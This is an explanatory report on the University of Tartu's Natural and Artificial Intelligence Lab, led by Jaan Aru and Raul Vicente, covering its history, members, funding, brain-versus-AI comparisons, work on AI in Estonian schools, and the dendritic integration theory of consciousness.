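# Jaan Aru's research group at the University of Tartu: history, people and research

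## Where did the group come from, and who works in it?

The Natural and Artificial Intelligence Lab is a research group in the Institute of Computer Science at the University of Tartu in Estonia. It is led jointly by Raul Vicente, who trained as a physicist, and Jaan Aru, who trained as a psychologist and then did a doctorate in brain research. Its members compare brains with artificial neural networks, hoping to learn about each from the other. On its website, the lab calls natural human intelligence "underrated" and argues that anyone who wants to build intelligent tools should try to figure out how the brain produces intelligence.

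The group, about a dozen people in Tartu, has a place in the international debate over conscious machines mainly because of Aru. In 2020 he and two colleagues in Berlin proposed a theory that ties consciousness to events inside single brain cells. In 2023 he and two other neuroscientists argued in the journal *Trends in Neurosciences* that current AI systems are not conscious. Aru works in a computer science institute, though many computer scientists think these systems might be conscious, or soon will be. He argues his position firmly, and the American neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired titled its interview with him *BI 231 Jaan Aru Conscious AI Not Even Close*.

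Consciousness, in this debate, means having experiences at all. Aru (2024) gives the example of a pinch in *Sekeldused ja seiklused teadvuseteaduse ja tehisaru tihnikutes*, an essay he wrote on winning Estonia's national science prize. A researcher can follow the signal from the skin to the brain and trace the pain-related processes there, but the question of consciousness is where the unpleasant feeling comes from. Consciousness is distinct from intelligent behaviour, and a system might have one without the other.

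The neural correlate of consciousness is the brain activity that goes with an experience itself, rather than the activity that precedes or follows it. These are hard to separate in practice. When a volunteer notices a faint picture on some trials and misses it on others, brain activity will differ between the two, but some of the difference may come from how alert the volunteer was beforehand, and some from remembering or reporting the picture afterwards.

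The group was first named after computational neuroscience, the study of the brain with mathematical models, simulation and data analysis. A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple units. It learns from data how strong the connections between the units should be. Systems such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are deep neural networks trained to predict text.

### From Frankfurt to Tartu

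Aru finished school in Tartu in 2004 and studied psychology at Humboldt University in Berlin until 2008. He writes that the question of how a material brain can give rise to feeling drew him to science. From 2009 to 2014 he was a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research and Goethe University in Frankfurt. He says he worked there with the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Wolf Singer on consciousness and neural oscillations, the rhythmic activity of groups of neurons. In 2012 Aru, Melloni, Singer and the psychologist Talis Bachmann published *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, a paper on how to separate the brain activity that accompanies an experience from the activity that causes or follows it.

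Vicente came to the same institute from physics. He took his doctorate at the University of the Balearic Islands in Spain, according to Robohub's *Raul Vicente*, and then became a postdoctoral researcher in Frankfurt. His biography on the Natural and Artificial Intelligence Lab's site says he spent seven years there and "tried to learn some biology" before moving to Tartu to work on the computational side. A 2011 paper from his Frankfurt period is still listed first among the lab's three top publications. It concerns transfer entropy, a measure of how much the past of one signal improves the prediction of another. Neuroscientists use it to estimate which parts of the brain influence which, without assuming a particular model of the influence.

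The lab began as Vicente's. He came to Tartu in 2013, at first to the bioinformatics group, and has headed the computational neuroscience group since that year, according to a brochure of the Estonian Centre of Excellence in ICT Research. Kuzovkin, one of his first students, writes in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he began his doctorate in the "Computational Neuroscience Lab" in 2013. If Vicente went straight from Frankfurt to Tartu, as his biography suggests, he and Aru had by then spent about four years at the same institute.

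Aru followed in 2014. He came home to work on artificial intelligence and also supervised virtual reality projects. Robohub's *Jaan Aru*, a short profile from his first years back, contains the idea that has run through the group's work ever since, that understanding how brains produce intelligent behaviour could be a shortcut to building intelligent machines. By 2015 he had co-authored one of the lab's first deep learning papers, about programs that learn to play the video game Pong with and against each other. That paper has two authors called J. Aru, Jaan and Juhan, so initials alone may not identify him in the early publications.

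In 2018 Aru left again, this time on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who move between countries. He joined the Berlin laboratory of Matthew Larkum, who studies how the cortex works. Aru recalls that he had grown tired of consciousness research by then and did not plan to do any in Berlin. A colleague's unpublished data on brain cells under anaesthesia changed his mind. He returned to Estonia in 2020 and became an associate professor at the institute in 2021.

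### A new name

The group kept its old name through the Berlin years and for a while after, and probably changed it towards the end of 2022. In the autumn of 2019 Vicente's course, University of Tartu's *Introduction to Computational Neuroscience (MTAT.03.291)*, still directed students to the Computational Neuroscience Lab's web address, and the 2021 brochure with Vicente's interview has a photograph of the "Research group of Computational Neuroscience". The present name was in use by January 2023. Aru's profile on the new site, Natural and Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Jaan Aru* (2022), was last edited on the 27th of that month. Its creation date is November 2022, though that may be left over from the website template. In the spring of 2023 Aru, Vicente and two doctoral students ran University of Tartu's *Artificial and Natural Intelligence Seminar (MTAT.03.292)* and sent participants to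 the new address, though the seminar's chat channel still used the old name's abbreviation.

The reason for the new name has to be inferred, but this is not difficult. In slides for a November 2021 talk, *From natural to artificial intelligence*, Aru (2021) gave the mission as "Develop artificial intelligence by understanding natural intelligence". According to the talk, the brain answers quickly on a task it has trained on for a long time, but on a new task it searches, trying many possibilities and refining the solution over time. Aru wanted to know how to develop AI algorithms with that in mind. The new name roughly restates this mission. It also leaves room for work on education, creativity and virtual reality, which would not fit well under computational neuroscience. Vicente had been describing an exchange of ideas between brain research and AI before the change, so the new name seems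 to reflect what the group was already doing.

### Members and alumni

Both leaders have posts in the institute's Data Science Chair, a department that also covers machine learning and bioinformatics. On 30 October 2026, the University of Tartu's staff list, *Institute of Computer Science*, listed Vicente as professor of data science and a vice head of the institute. Aru was still an associate professor, in computational neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

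The lab's list of members is out of date. Three people it lists as doctoral students have since finished, and the lab's list of publications stops in 2023. The table compares the lab's list of members with the university's. Doctoral students at Tartu usually hold the post of "junior research fellow".

| Member | On the lab's site | At the university, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kadi Tulver | Researcher | Absent from the Data Science Chair's list |
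| Madis Vasser | Researcher | Research fellow of virtual reality, half-time |
| Marharyta Domnich | Doctoral student | PhD; AI engineer, on extended leave |
| Karl Kristjan Kaup | Doctoral student | PhD; specialist of computational neuroscience |
| Tarun Khajuria | Doctoral student | PhD; AI engineer |
| Taavi Kivisik | Doctoral student | Junior research fellow of artificial intelligence |
| Mary-Ann Kubre | Doctoral student | Junior research fellow in computational neuroscience |
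| Kristjan-Julius Laak | Doctoral student | Junior research fellow of artificial intelligence |
| Taavi Luik | Doctoral student | Junior research fellow |
| Jesus Reyes | Doctoral student | Junior research fellow of computational neuroscience |

Tulver was still involved in the autumn of 2024, when she helped teach *Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, a University of Tartu course that Aru gives with colleagues from the lab. The lab may also have newcomers it has not listed on its site. One possibility is Francisco Jose Maldonado Torralba, whom the university employs as a research fellow in computational neuroscience, the group's field.

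The group is active, regardless of the state of its website. Laak and Aru published a paper on AI and personalised learning in 2025. In the spring of 2026 Kaup and Luik, introduced as "from NAIL", led the University of Tartu's *Tehisliku ja loomuliku mõistuse seminar* (seminar on artificial and natural intelligence). Their topic was how psychedelic drugs might affect inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that let a brain or a program generalise from limited data.

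Ilya Kuzovkin, an early member of the group, began working for OffWorld, a robotics company in California, while he was a doctoral student. After finishing his thesis in 2020, he led the company's machine learning research. In 2022 he was lead data scientist at Omniscient Neurotechnology, a brain-imaging company in Sydney, and from 2023 he ran a consultancy there. The University of Tartu now lists him again, as a research fellow in artificial intelligence and neuroscience.

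Ardi Tampuu is now a lecturer in artificial intelligence at the institute. He studied bioinformatics in Lyon before joining the lab for his doctorate, as he recounts in Robohub's *Ardi Tampuu*. He later led the Tartu side of a project with the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm that used machine learning to look for unknown viruses in DNA samples. Tambet Matiisen is a project manager in the same chair. He came from industry, where he had founded a software company, according to Robohub's *Tambet Matiisen*. Kristjan Korjus, who hosted the code for the students' attempt to reproduce DeepMind's Atari-playing program, no longer has a post there.

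### Grants

Most of the figures for the group's funding come from a 2025 letter, *Tartu Ülikooli arvutiteaduse instituudi Esildis ja põhjendus akadeemikukandidaadi Jaan Aru esitamiseks tehisaru valdkonnas*, in which the university's Institute of Computer Science proposed Aru for membership of the Estonian Academy of Sciences. The letter covers three current projects, of which Aru leads only the smallest. The Estonian Research Council is paying €338,500 for this project, which compares people and AI systems in different situations and experiments to study the "processing cycle" of human intelligence at the level of behaviour, neurons and algorithms.

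The largest sum, €7 million from the Ministry of Education and Research, goes to the Estonian Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence, led by Meelis Kull, professor of artificial intelligence at Tartu. Only a fraction of it can reach the lab. In a presentation to the Academy, Kull (2025) counted thirteen research groups in the centre: eight at the University of Tartu, four at Tallinn University of Technology and one at the company Cybernetica. He listed Aru and Vicente as heads of separate groups, so their joint lab counts as two of the thirteen. Aru's group has the task of studying AI in education, which fits his role as head of research for AI Leap, a national programme that brings AI into Estonian schools.

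Kuldar Taveter, professor of information systems at the institute, leads the third project, on human-centred digital solutions. The Estonian Research Council funds the project with €916,920. Aru's group has to work out which AI-based solutions should count as human-centred.

Vicente has also brought in funding of his own. In the interview for the Estonian Centre of Excellence in ICT Research, he described Trust AI, a four-year European project with universities in Portugal, France and the Netherlands and three organisations with practical problems to solve, including a hospital and a retailer. The project aims to develop AI that can explain its decisions. The Tartu team planned to draw on what psychologists know about the explanations people give and prefer, then have volunteers rate a program's explanations.

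### The science prize and the Academy

Aru received the Young Scientist Prize of the President of Estonia in 2019 and the National Science Prize in 2024, as e-Governance Conference's *Dr. Jaan Aru* (2024) records. The second was an award in the exact sciences, an unusual category for someone with a doctorate in psychology. It honoured a series of papers under a title that translates roughly as "Mapping the similarities and differences between mind and AI systems". (The Estonian has a pun in it that nobody could have avoided: *aru* means reason or mind, and *tehisaru* is the word for AI.)

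Aru says the series began with the 2020 theory of consciousness and ended with two papers from 2023, one setting out anatomical differences between the brain and deep neural networks and the other arguing against conscious AI. Over the same four years he also worked on how new ideas arise in the brain. Nearly all of this work is theory and review, and he wrote the main papers with neuroscientists outside Estonia. The prize is therefore good evidence of Aru's standing as a theorist, but much weaker evidence about the experiments that the lab's students run in Tartu.

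In its letter to the Academy, the Institute of Computer Science (Tartu Ülikooli arvutiteaduse instituut) acknowledged that Aru's best-known AI papers are theoretical, but argued that a young field needs people who propose its basic principles. It also argued that Estonia's strength should lie in combining AI with brain science and psychology, because the country cannot match Google or OpenAI in building large systems. The institute also cited his public work: more than 300 talks in five years, popular books on the brain and on creativity, and three national awards for science communication.

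Twenty-nine candidates competed for nine seats in the Academy, according to Sirp's *Üheksale akadeemikukohale on 29 kandidaati* (2025). Election requires two-thirds of the votes of the members present. On 3 December 2025 the Academy filled seven of the seats. The University of Tartu reported that the seat in artificial intelligence went to Kull, who researches how to make an AI system's stated confidence match how often it is right.

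Aru has continued to advise the Academy without being a member. According to the Academy's minutes (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2026), he attended a meeting of its commission on AI and the brain in January 2026, along with Kull and the President of Estonia, Alar Karis. The Academy will elect new members again on 9 December 2026. Sirp's *Teaduste akadeemia kuulutab välja kuue akadeemiku valimised* (2026) lists the six fields with a vacancy, which include philosophy and educational research but not artificial intelligence.

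## What has the group found by comparing AI systems with human brains and minds?

The group's comparisons began in the 2010s with small neural networks that played video games or recognised pictures. These experiments are dated by the standards of 2026, but they raised a question that still comes up in the group's work: if a program behaves like a person, or its inner activity resembles a brain's, how much else does it have in common with humans?

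### Two networks play Pong

Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. The program tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and learns to choose the actions that bring more reward over time. In a common version, Q-learning, the program estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each available action. After every move, it corrects the estimate using the reward it received and its estimate of what the new situation is worth. A video game has too many possible screens for a table of such estimates, so the AI company DeepMind trained deep neural networks to compute them from the image. These "deep Q-networks" outplayed people at a range of Atari games.

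In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues had two such networks play Pong together, a game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Each network received the screen image and its own rewards but could not communicate with the other. The researchers varied only ρ (rho), the reward for getting the ball past the other player.

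| Version | Reward for scoring | Reward for missing | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Intermediate | ρ, between +1 and −1 | −1 | ρ − 1 |
| Cooperative | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At ρ = +1, as in ordinary Pong, one player gains a point when the other loses one. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever either misses, and neither can gain one, so the best they can do is keep the ball in play.

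Each pair trained for 12.5 million time steps. At first the networks moved entirely at random, but over the first million steps the share of random moves fell to 5%. The researchers then had each pair play ten games and counted what happened.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
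| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive players served quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls. Some cooperative exchanges ended with both paddles at the top edge of the screen, passing the ball back and forth in a straight line. This position helped because a random move could push a paddle off course in only one direction. The cooperative players also stopped choosing to serve, because play could only bring them penalties. The game then restarted only when a random move launched the ball.

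The change from competition to cooperation was uneven. Rallies became shorter as ρ fell to zero, and very long ones appeared only at −0.75 and below. Even there the standard deviation was above 500 hits, because the players found the stable strategy in some exchanges but not in others. "Cooperation" describes only how the networks played. Each was reducing its own penalties, and the experiment gives no reason to think that either represented what the other was trying to do.

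### An image network and a hundred brains

The group's other early experiment compared activity inside an image-recognition network with activity in the human brain. Brain-scanning studies had already found that the early layers of such networks resemble the first visual areas of the brain, and that later layers resemble later areas. In *Activations of deep convolutional neural networks are aligned with gamma band activity*, Kuzovkin, Vicente and colleagues (2018) asked whether this resemblance was specific to particular frequencies of brain activity. They were most interested in the gamma band, fast rhythms that neuroscientists had long linked to recognising objects.

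The recordings came from 100 epilepsy patients in Grenoble and Lyon who had electrodes implanted deep in their brains for medical reasons. The electrodes gave the researchers 11,293 recording sites. The patients looked at 250 pictures of houses, faces, animals, scenes and tools, each for a fifth of a second. The researchers fed the same pictures to AlexNet, a widely used image-recognition network with eight processing layers.

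The researchers used representational similarity analysis because an electrode's signal and the activity of an artificial layer are different kinds of quantity and can't be compared directly. For each electrode, they calculated how much the response to each picture differed from the response to every other picture. They did the same for each layer of the network, then measured how well the two sets of differences agreed. Agreement is high if, for example, an electrode site and a layer both respond very differently to a face and a house but similarly to two faces. The researchers reshuffled the brain responses 10,000 times to see how much agreement could arise by chance.

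Finally, the researchers checked whether sites further along the brain's visual pathway matched later layers of the network. They used an alignment score on which 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no match. Low gamma activity (31–70 cycles per second) scored 0.60 from 50 to 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and stayed above 0.5 in the two later periods. High gamma activity reached 0.32 at most. The match depended on what the network had learned, since the low gamma scores fell to between −0.17 and 0.16, none of them significant, when the researchers used an untrained network instead.

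The match was coarse, though. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at the lower visual areas and the first five layers, or only at the higher areas and the last three layers. The correspondence was between two broad stages of processing, and AlexNet is itself built in two parts. The alignment does not prove that the brain and the network compute in the same way, because two systems can sort pictures into similar groups by different means. It also does not prove that gamma rhythms cause recognition. Kuzovkin and colleagues noted that the network explained only part of the variation in the brain's responses, and they expected other kinds of network to surpass it.

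### Shortcuts in understanding other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others see, believe, want or intend. The classic test for children uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally hides a marble and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will point to the original hiding place.

In the review *Mind the Gap* (2022; journal version 2023), Aru, Labash and colleagues argued that a network can pass tests of theory of mind without having one. Training rewards only success at the task, so the network may instead learn a simpler rule that earns the same reward, which researchers call a shortcut. A harder task does not remove the problem, because no task requires only theory of mind.

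Their main example was an experiment from their own lab, reported in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019). It borrowed a situation from research on chimpanzees, in which a subordinate animal should take food only when a dominant one cannot see it. The trained program did this correctly, but a rule about the rival's position and direction relative to the food would produce the same behaviour, so the program need not have worked out what its rival could see. The review also covered another of the lab's experiments, in which three programs had to spread out over three landmarks. They might have inferred each other's intentions, or just used the starting positions of all three.

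Aru and colleagues showed that the experiments could not rule out these shortcuts, not that the programs had used them. They also noted that adults rely on shortcuts when they are busy with something else, and that researchers still argue about whether infants and chimpanzees do, which weakens any simple contrast between real understanding and tricks. But people can also reason about beliefs flexibly in new situations, and a narrow task cannot show whether a network can do the same. Aru and colleagues recommended training AI programs in open-ended worlds with many possible tasks, perhaps combined with language models. They also recommended looking inside the network for a component that represents another agent's belief, then removing it to see whether the program still succeeds.

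The argument was about programs trained by reinforcement learning, and some later evidence on such specialised networks supports it. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributed one network's success on a false-belief test mainly to patterns in its training data, about a tenth of which were false-belief scenarios. Large language models are a harder case. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raised the same concern about them, citing an earlier finding that small changes to a test could sharply reduce correct answers.

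In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two containers of fruit a character would open, given what the character believed and liked and how far away each container was. They then turned every case into a logically identical choice between two film screenings. On each task, the model's answers were closest to those of a human-like reasoner. But its predictions on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.48, which is low for a model that is supposed to be applying one understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The result is dated, since they tested a May 2024 version of the model in November 2024.

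Newer models do better, including on tests where they have to act on their predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, where a worker decides whether to shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 did about as well as people, and most of the other models did worse. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average against every type of opponent. Its results improved as the opponents' reasoning became deeper, while people's results got slightly worse.

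The crudest shortcuts don't easily explain this. In the worker's game, a model of a player who considers how its own moves influence the opponent fitted GPT-5's choices better than a model of one who repeats whatever has worked. This is still an inference from behaviour, and the opponents followed fixed algorithms that a player good at finding patterns might exploit.

Other researchers have now looked inside language models, as the review recommended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, that found internal activity distinguishing a character's belief from what the reader knows. Changing that activity changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, so it was not just a by-product. However, the representation of the character's belief shifted with changes of wording that should not affect it.

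The review's advice on method has therefore held up better than its pessimism would if applied to current language models. The best of these models can do much of what people use theory of mind to do. It is still unclear whether they do it the way humans do, and test scores alone will not settle the question.

The lab has also used language models to study people's judgements. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Marharyta Domnich and colleagues (2025) asked 206 people to rate 30 explanations on eight qualities. The explanations were of the kind "if your income had been higher, the bank would have approved the loan". The researchers then trained language models to predict the ratings, which they sorted into three levels. The best model reached 85% accuracy, against 63% without the extra training. Such a model could provide an easy first check on whether people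 will find an AI system's explanation satisfactory, though predicting their ratings is a much narrower skill than understanding the reasons for them.

### Insight and creativity

Aru and colleagues at the lab have also studied how people arrive at new ideas. In *Mental Navigation and the Neural Mechanisms of Insight* (2023), Aru, Larkum and two others proposed that the brain moves among ideas using some of the mechanisms it uses to navigate space. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains cells that become active at particular places, and a cell can suddenly start responding to a place. They suggest that a sudden insight may depend on a similarly quick change in the connections between cells, and that letting the mind wander helps by bringing separate pieces of knowledge together. This hypothesis draws on several fields, and much of the cellular evidence for it comes from rodents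 navigating, not from people solving problems.

In *Restructuring Insight* (2023), Kadi Tulver, Aru and two colleagues reviewed research on sudden understanding in problem-solving, meditation, psychotherapy, psychedelic experiences and delusions. They argued that the same kind of event is central to all five. Delusions show that an idea can feel just like an insight and still be false.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Internal Processes of Creativity* (2025), Aru accepts that AI systems and people can produce similar work, but argues that the processes behind it differ and that the process itself has value for people. People who hand the work to AI may not develop the skill or connect the knowledge, and people who all use the same systems may end up with less varied ideas. Better models would not refute this argument, because it does not depend on AI's output being poor. Its claims about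 harm to people need testing, and schools are an obvious place to do it.

### Learning with AI

Many educational programs choose each pupil's next exercise using a map of the subject and a running estimate of what the pupil knows. In *AI and Personalized Learning*, Laak and Aru (2024) compared research on these systems with the educational goals set by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These goals include the ability to direct one's own learning and general skills such as critical thinking.

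They accept that adaptive programs can raise scores, and cite one that produced scores 2.5 times as high as an ordinary online course did. Their main objection is that performance during practice is a poor guide to lasting learning. Repeating the same material over and over improves results in the short term but not in the long term. Mistakes make pupils look worse but often help them remember and apply the material later. A system that optimises immediate scores may therefore steer pupils towards weaker study methods.

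Laak and Aru also worry that a program that leads pupils from exercise to exercise makes the decisions for them. They compare these pupils to the passive kitten in a 1963 experiment, in which two kittens, otherwise raised in darkness, saw the world only from a carousel. One walked around by itself and developed normal vision, while the other rode in a basket and did not. The comparison is not evidence about pupils, but Laak and Aru also cite a more relevant study, in which students' ability to manage their own learning declined while they used a learning platform. They also name programs that train this ability, including one in which pupils learn by teaching a computer character. They want pupils to learn through a combination of AI, teachers and work with other pupils.

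Newer experiments are more favourable to AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI learned more in the same amount of time, as measured by tests without AI taken immediately and a week later. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors, though a human tutor checked every message it drafted. These results count against any general claim that AI prevents learning, but they leave its longer-term effects open, because a week is short and a test on one subject does not measure whether pupils can direct their own studies.

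### AI Leap

Aru is head of research for AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe* in Estonian), which gives him an unusually large setting to study these questions. The state and private technology entrepreneurs started the programme together, and planned to reach 20,000 upper secondary students and 4,700 teachers in its first phase, and another 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers in 2026. By September 2026 it was expanding into vocational schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

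Its learning app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for education, as Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The app is meant to guide students towards an answer by asking questions instead of supplying one. This fits Aru's view of learning. "If a person doesn't think or make an effort, it isn't learning," he says in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026). However, students can get the full answer from an ordinary chatbot. e-Governance Academy describes a trial in ten schools in autumn 2025, after which students said they enjoyed and trusted the app more.

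Take-up was modest at first. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the app opened to all students in late January 2026, and by March 7,700 had activated accounts. Just under half of those students used it each week, less than a fifth of the 20,000 in the original plan. Schools also differed widely. One participant in the programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools that spring, and wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that at some schools people did not know how to create an account.

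The main test is a randomised trial of nearly 20,000 students, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. The measuring tools classify how students interact with the AI and follow their results over time. They also include standard tests of thinking, and schools can add exam scores and attendance records. This is much closer to what Laak and Aru asked for than a single test after a lesson. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time* reports that OpenAI developed the tools with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. Independent analysis of the data is therefore important, because the company whose model runs the app also helped to design the measure of its effects. It may also be hard to keep a clean comparison group when the app is open to everyone and other chatbots are easy to access.

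Apolitical reported that the effect on learning was not yet known and that findings were due later in 2026. Building the app has already raised new research questions. In *Developing a General Personal Tutor for Education*, Aru and Laak (2025) argue that the practical decisions in designing a nationwide tutor expose specific gaps in scientists' knowledge of how people learn.

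## How did the Berlin work change the group's account of consciousness?

In Frankfurt, Aru worked on how to find the brain activity that goes with an experience. In Berlin, he and his colleagues proposed a mechanism for it inside single cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The Frankfurt work was about why a person notices one picture and misses another, and the Berlin theory also covers why the same person has no experiences at all under anaesthesia.

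### The trouble with comparing seen and unseen

In *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (2012), Aru, Bachmann and colleagues argued that the usual comparison of brain activity for noticed and missed pictures also picks up the causes and consequences of the experience. That could explain why published results disagreed so much. Some researchers found a difference within about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, others only after 300.

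One of their examples comes from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that is important for memory. Some cells there fire when a patient reports recognising a picture and stay silent otherwise, so reliably that a researcher can sort the trials by the cells' firing alone. But patients who have lost this region still see what is in front of them, although they don't remember it later. The firing is therefore part of storing the experience, which is a consequence of having it, rather than what produces it.

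Aru and colleagues doubted that any single experiment could separate the causes, correlate and consequences of consciousness. They suspected that comparing waking with deep sleep had the same weakness, since people who are awake also think, remember and form intentions. Their concern also applies to the anaesthesia experiments that Aru later built on.

### A cell with two input zones

The cortex has six layers, with layer 1 at the surface. A layer 5 pyramidal neuron has its cell body deep in the cortex and receives signals through branches called dendrites. Short dendrites surround the cell body, and one long dendrite extends to the surface and spreads out in layer 1. The dendrites around the cell body mainly receive signals from the senses. The branches in layer 1 receive feedback from other parts of the brain, including areas at later stages of processing. This feedback carries context,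 such as what the animal expects.

If dendrites were simple cables, the feedback would hardly matter, because a signal from the upper zone fades on its long way down. This would be odd. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, point out that layer 1 has the highest density of excitatory connections in the cortex. (Their title comes from the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who called pyramidal neurons "psychic cells" in the 1890s.)

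Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, found a way for the feedback to affect whether a cell fires. In living slices of rat cortex, they placed fine electrodes at up to three points on a single cell. In one cell, a current of 0.3 nanoamperes into the upper dendrite raised the voltage at the cell body by only 1.4 millivolts, far too little to make it fire. A current into the cell body produced one action potential, the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal to each other, which also travelled back up the long dendrite. When the researchers injected the upper current 5 milliseconds after the lower one, the two currents together set off a larger pulse in the upper dendrite, carried by calcium, and the cell fired a burst of action potentials.

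All 27 cells they tested did this, firing two or three pulses at about 100 per second. On average, the pulse from below halved the upper current needed to trigger the calcium pulse. If the upper input came more than about 10 milliseconds late, triggering the calcium pulse became slightly harder than usual. A signal from one inhibitory neuron could also cancel the calcium pulse and the burst without stopping the first action potential. The cell can therefore detect when sensory input arrives at nearly the same moment as matching feedback, and inhibition can separately switch this detection off.

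### What anaesthesia does to the cell

Anaesthesia has long been puzzling because people lose consciousness even though neurons in much of the cortex still fire and signals from the senses still reach it. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm proposed in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (2018) that different anaesthetics might all act on what the upper dendrites contribute. Mototaka Suzuki and Larkum reported the key experiment in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (*Cell*, 2020).

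They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, in mice. A small optical probe let them illuminate only the upper dendrites, imitating feedback. They then measured electrical activity at different depths along the dendrites, both in awake mice and under three anaesthetics (isoflurane, urethane, and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine). In awake mice, light on the upper dendrites quickly made the cells fire. Under all three anaesthetics, as Suzuki and Aru recount, the signal died out on its way down and produced few or no action potentials, which showed that the drugs had decoupled the two zones.

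Suzuki and Larkum also decoupled the cells in awake mice, in two ways. One was to block certain slow-acting receptors for the chemical messengers glutamate and acetylcholine. The other, which Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020) describe in *Dendritic Integration Theory*, was to silence the posteromedial nucleus, which sends signals to the upper dendrites. This nucleus is part of the thalamus, a structure at the centre of the brain with connections to the whole cortex.

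Suppose that something brushes a mouse's whisker, and consider one layer 5 cell in the area of cortex that deals with touch.

| Input | What the cell does |
|---|---|
| Lower zone only: the touch, without feedback | Fires, but a brief input gives a single pulse and no burst |
| Upper zone only: feedback, without a touch | Stays silent if the input is weak; strong stimulation can fire it in an awake animal |
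| Both zones, awake | Fires a burst, if the inputs arrive within a few milliseconds of each other |
| Both zones, under anaesthesia | Responds to the touch, while the feedback adds little or nothing |

The table combines Larkum and his colleagues' observations of the bursts in slices, which are neither awake nor anaesthetised, with the 2020 experiment, which stimulated only the upper zone. The last row is therefore an inference from the decoupling and from other evidence that sensory input can still make cortical cells fire under anaesthesia.

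### From the cell to the whole brain

A slice of rat cortex can couple its input zones, and nobody supposes that the slice is conscious. Coupling within cells cannot be enough, then, and this is where the rest of the thalamocortical system comes in. Aru, Suzuki and Larkum set out dendritic integration theory in *Cellular mechanisms of conscious processing* (2020), and Bachmann and colleagues developed the part played by the thalamus. Some of its pathways are specific. They carry signals from one sense, such as vision, to the middle layers of the matching cortical area. Others are non-specific and spread across many areas, ending partly in layer 1, among the upper dendrites. (This division is a simplification, since some thalamic cells connect in one way to one area and in the other way to another.)

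Layer 5 cells also send signals back to the thalamus, and those with the thickest upper dendrites may be the only cortical cells that can drive activity there. This creates a loop from the layer 5 cell to the non-specific thalamus and back to the upper dendrites of the same cell and many others. The cell also belongs to a second loop, in which cortical areas exchange signals to identify what is being seen, heard or remembered.

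According to the theory, a cell whose zones are coupled combines sensory input with context and sends the result to the thalamus, which spreads it widely and keeps the activity going. A decoupled cell may still fire when a sensory signal arrives, but context no longer affects its output, and the loop through the thalamus breaks. If enough cells decoupled along their dendrites, which are about a millimetre long, the brain-wide activity that accompanies consciousness would stop.

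*Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) had already suggested that these cells connect whether someone is conscious with what they are conscious of, which researchers usually studied separately. In the full theory, the cortex determines the content, and the thalamus controls whether it becomes conscious.

Several predictions follow. Processing that stays in the cortex and does not engage the non-specific thalamus should be unconscious, even if it affects behaviour. No single area of the cortex should be essential, because consciousness depends on an area's exchange with the thalamus. An experience should also lag behind its stimulus, because the signal needs time to travel round the loop. Bachmann and colleagues use this delay to explain masking, in which a second picture, shown in the same place 50 to 70 milliseconds after the first, can stop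 people from seeing the first. The first picture starts the loop, but by the time the signal returns from the thalamus, the cortex is already processing the second picture, so the signal helps that one become conscious instead.

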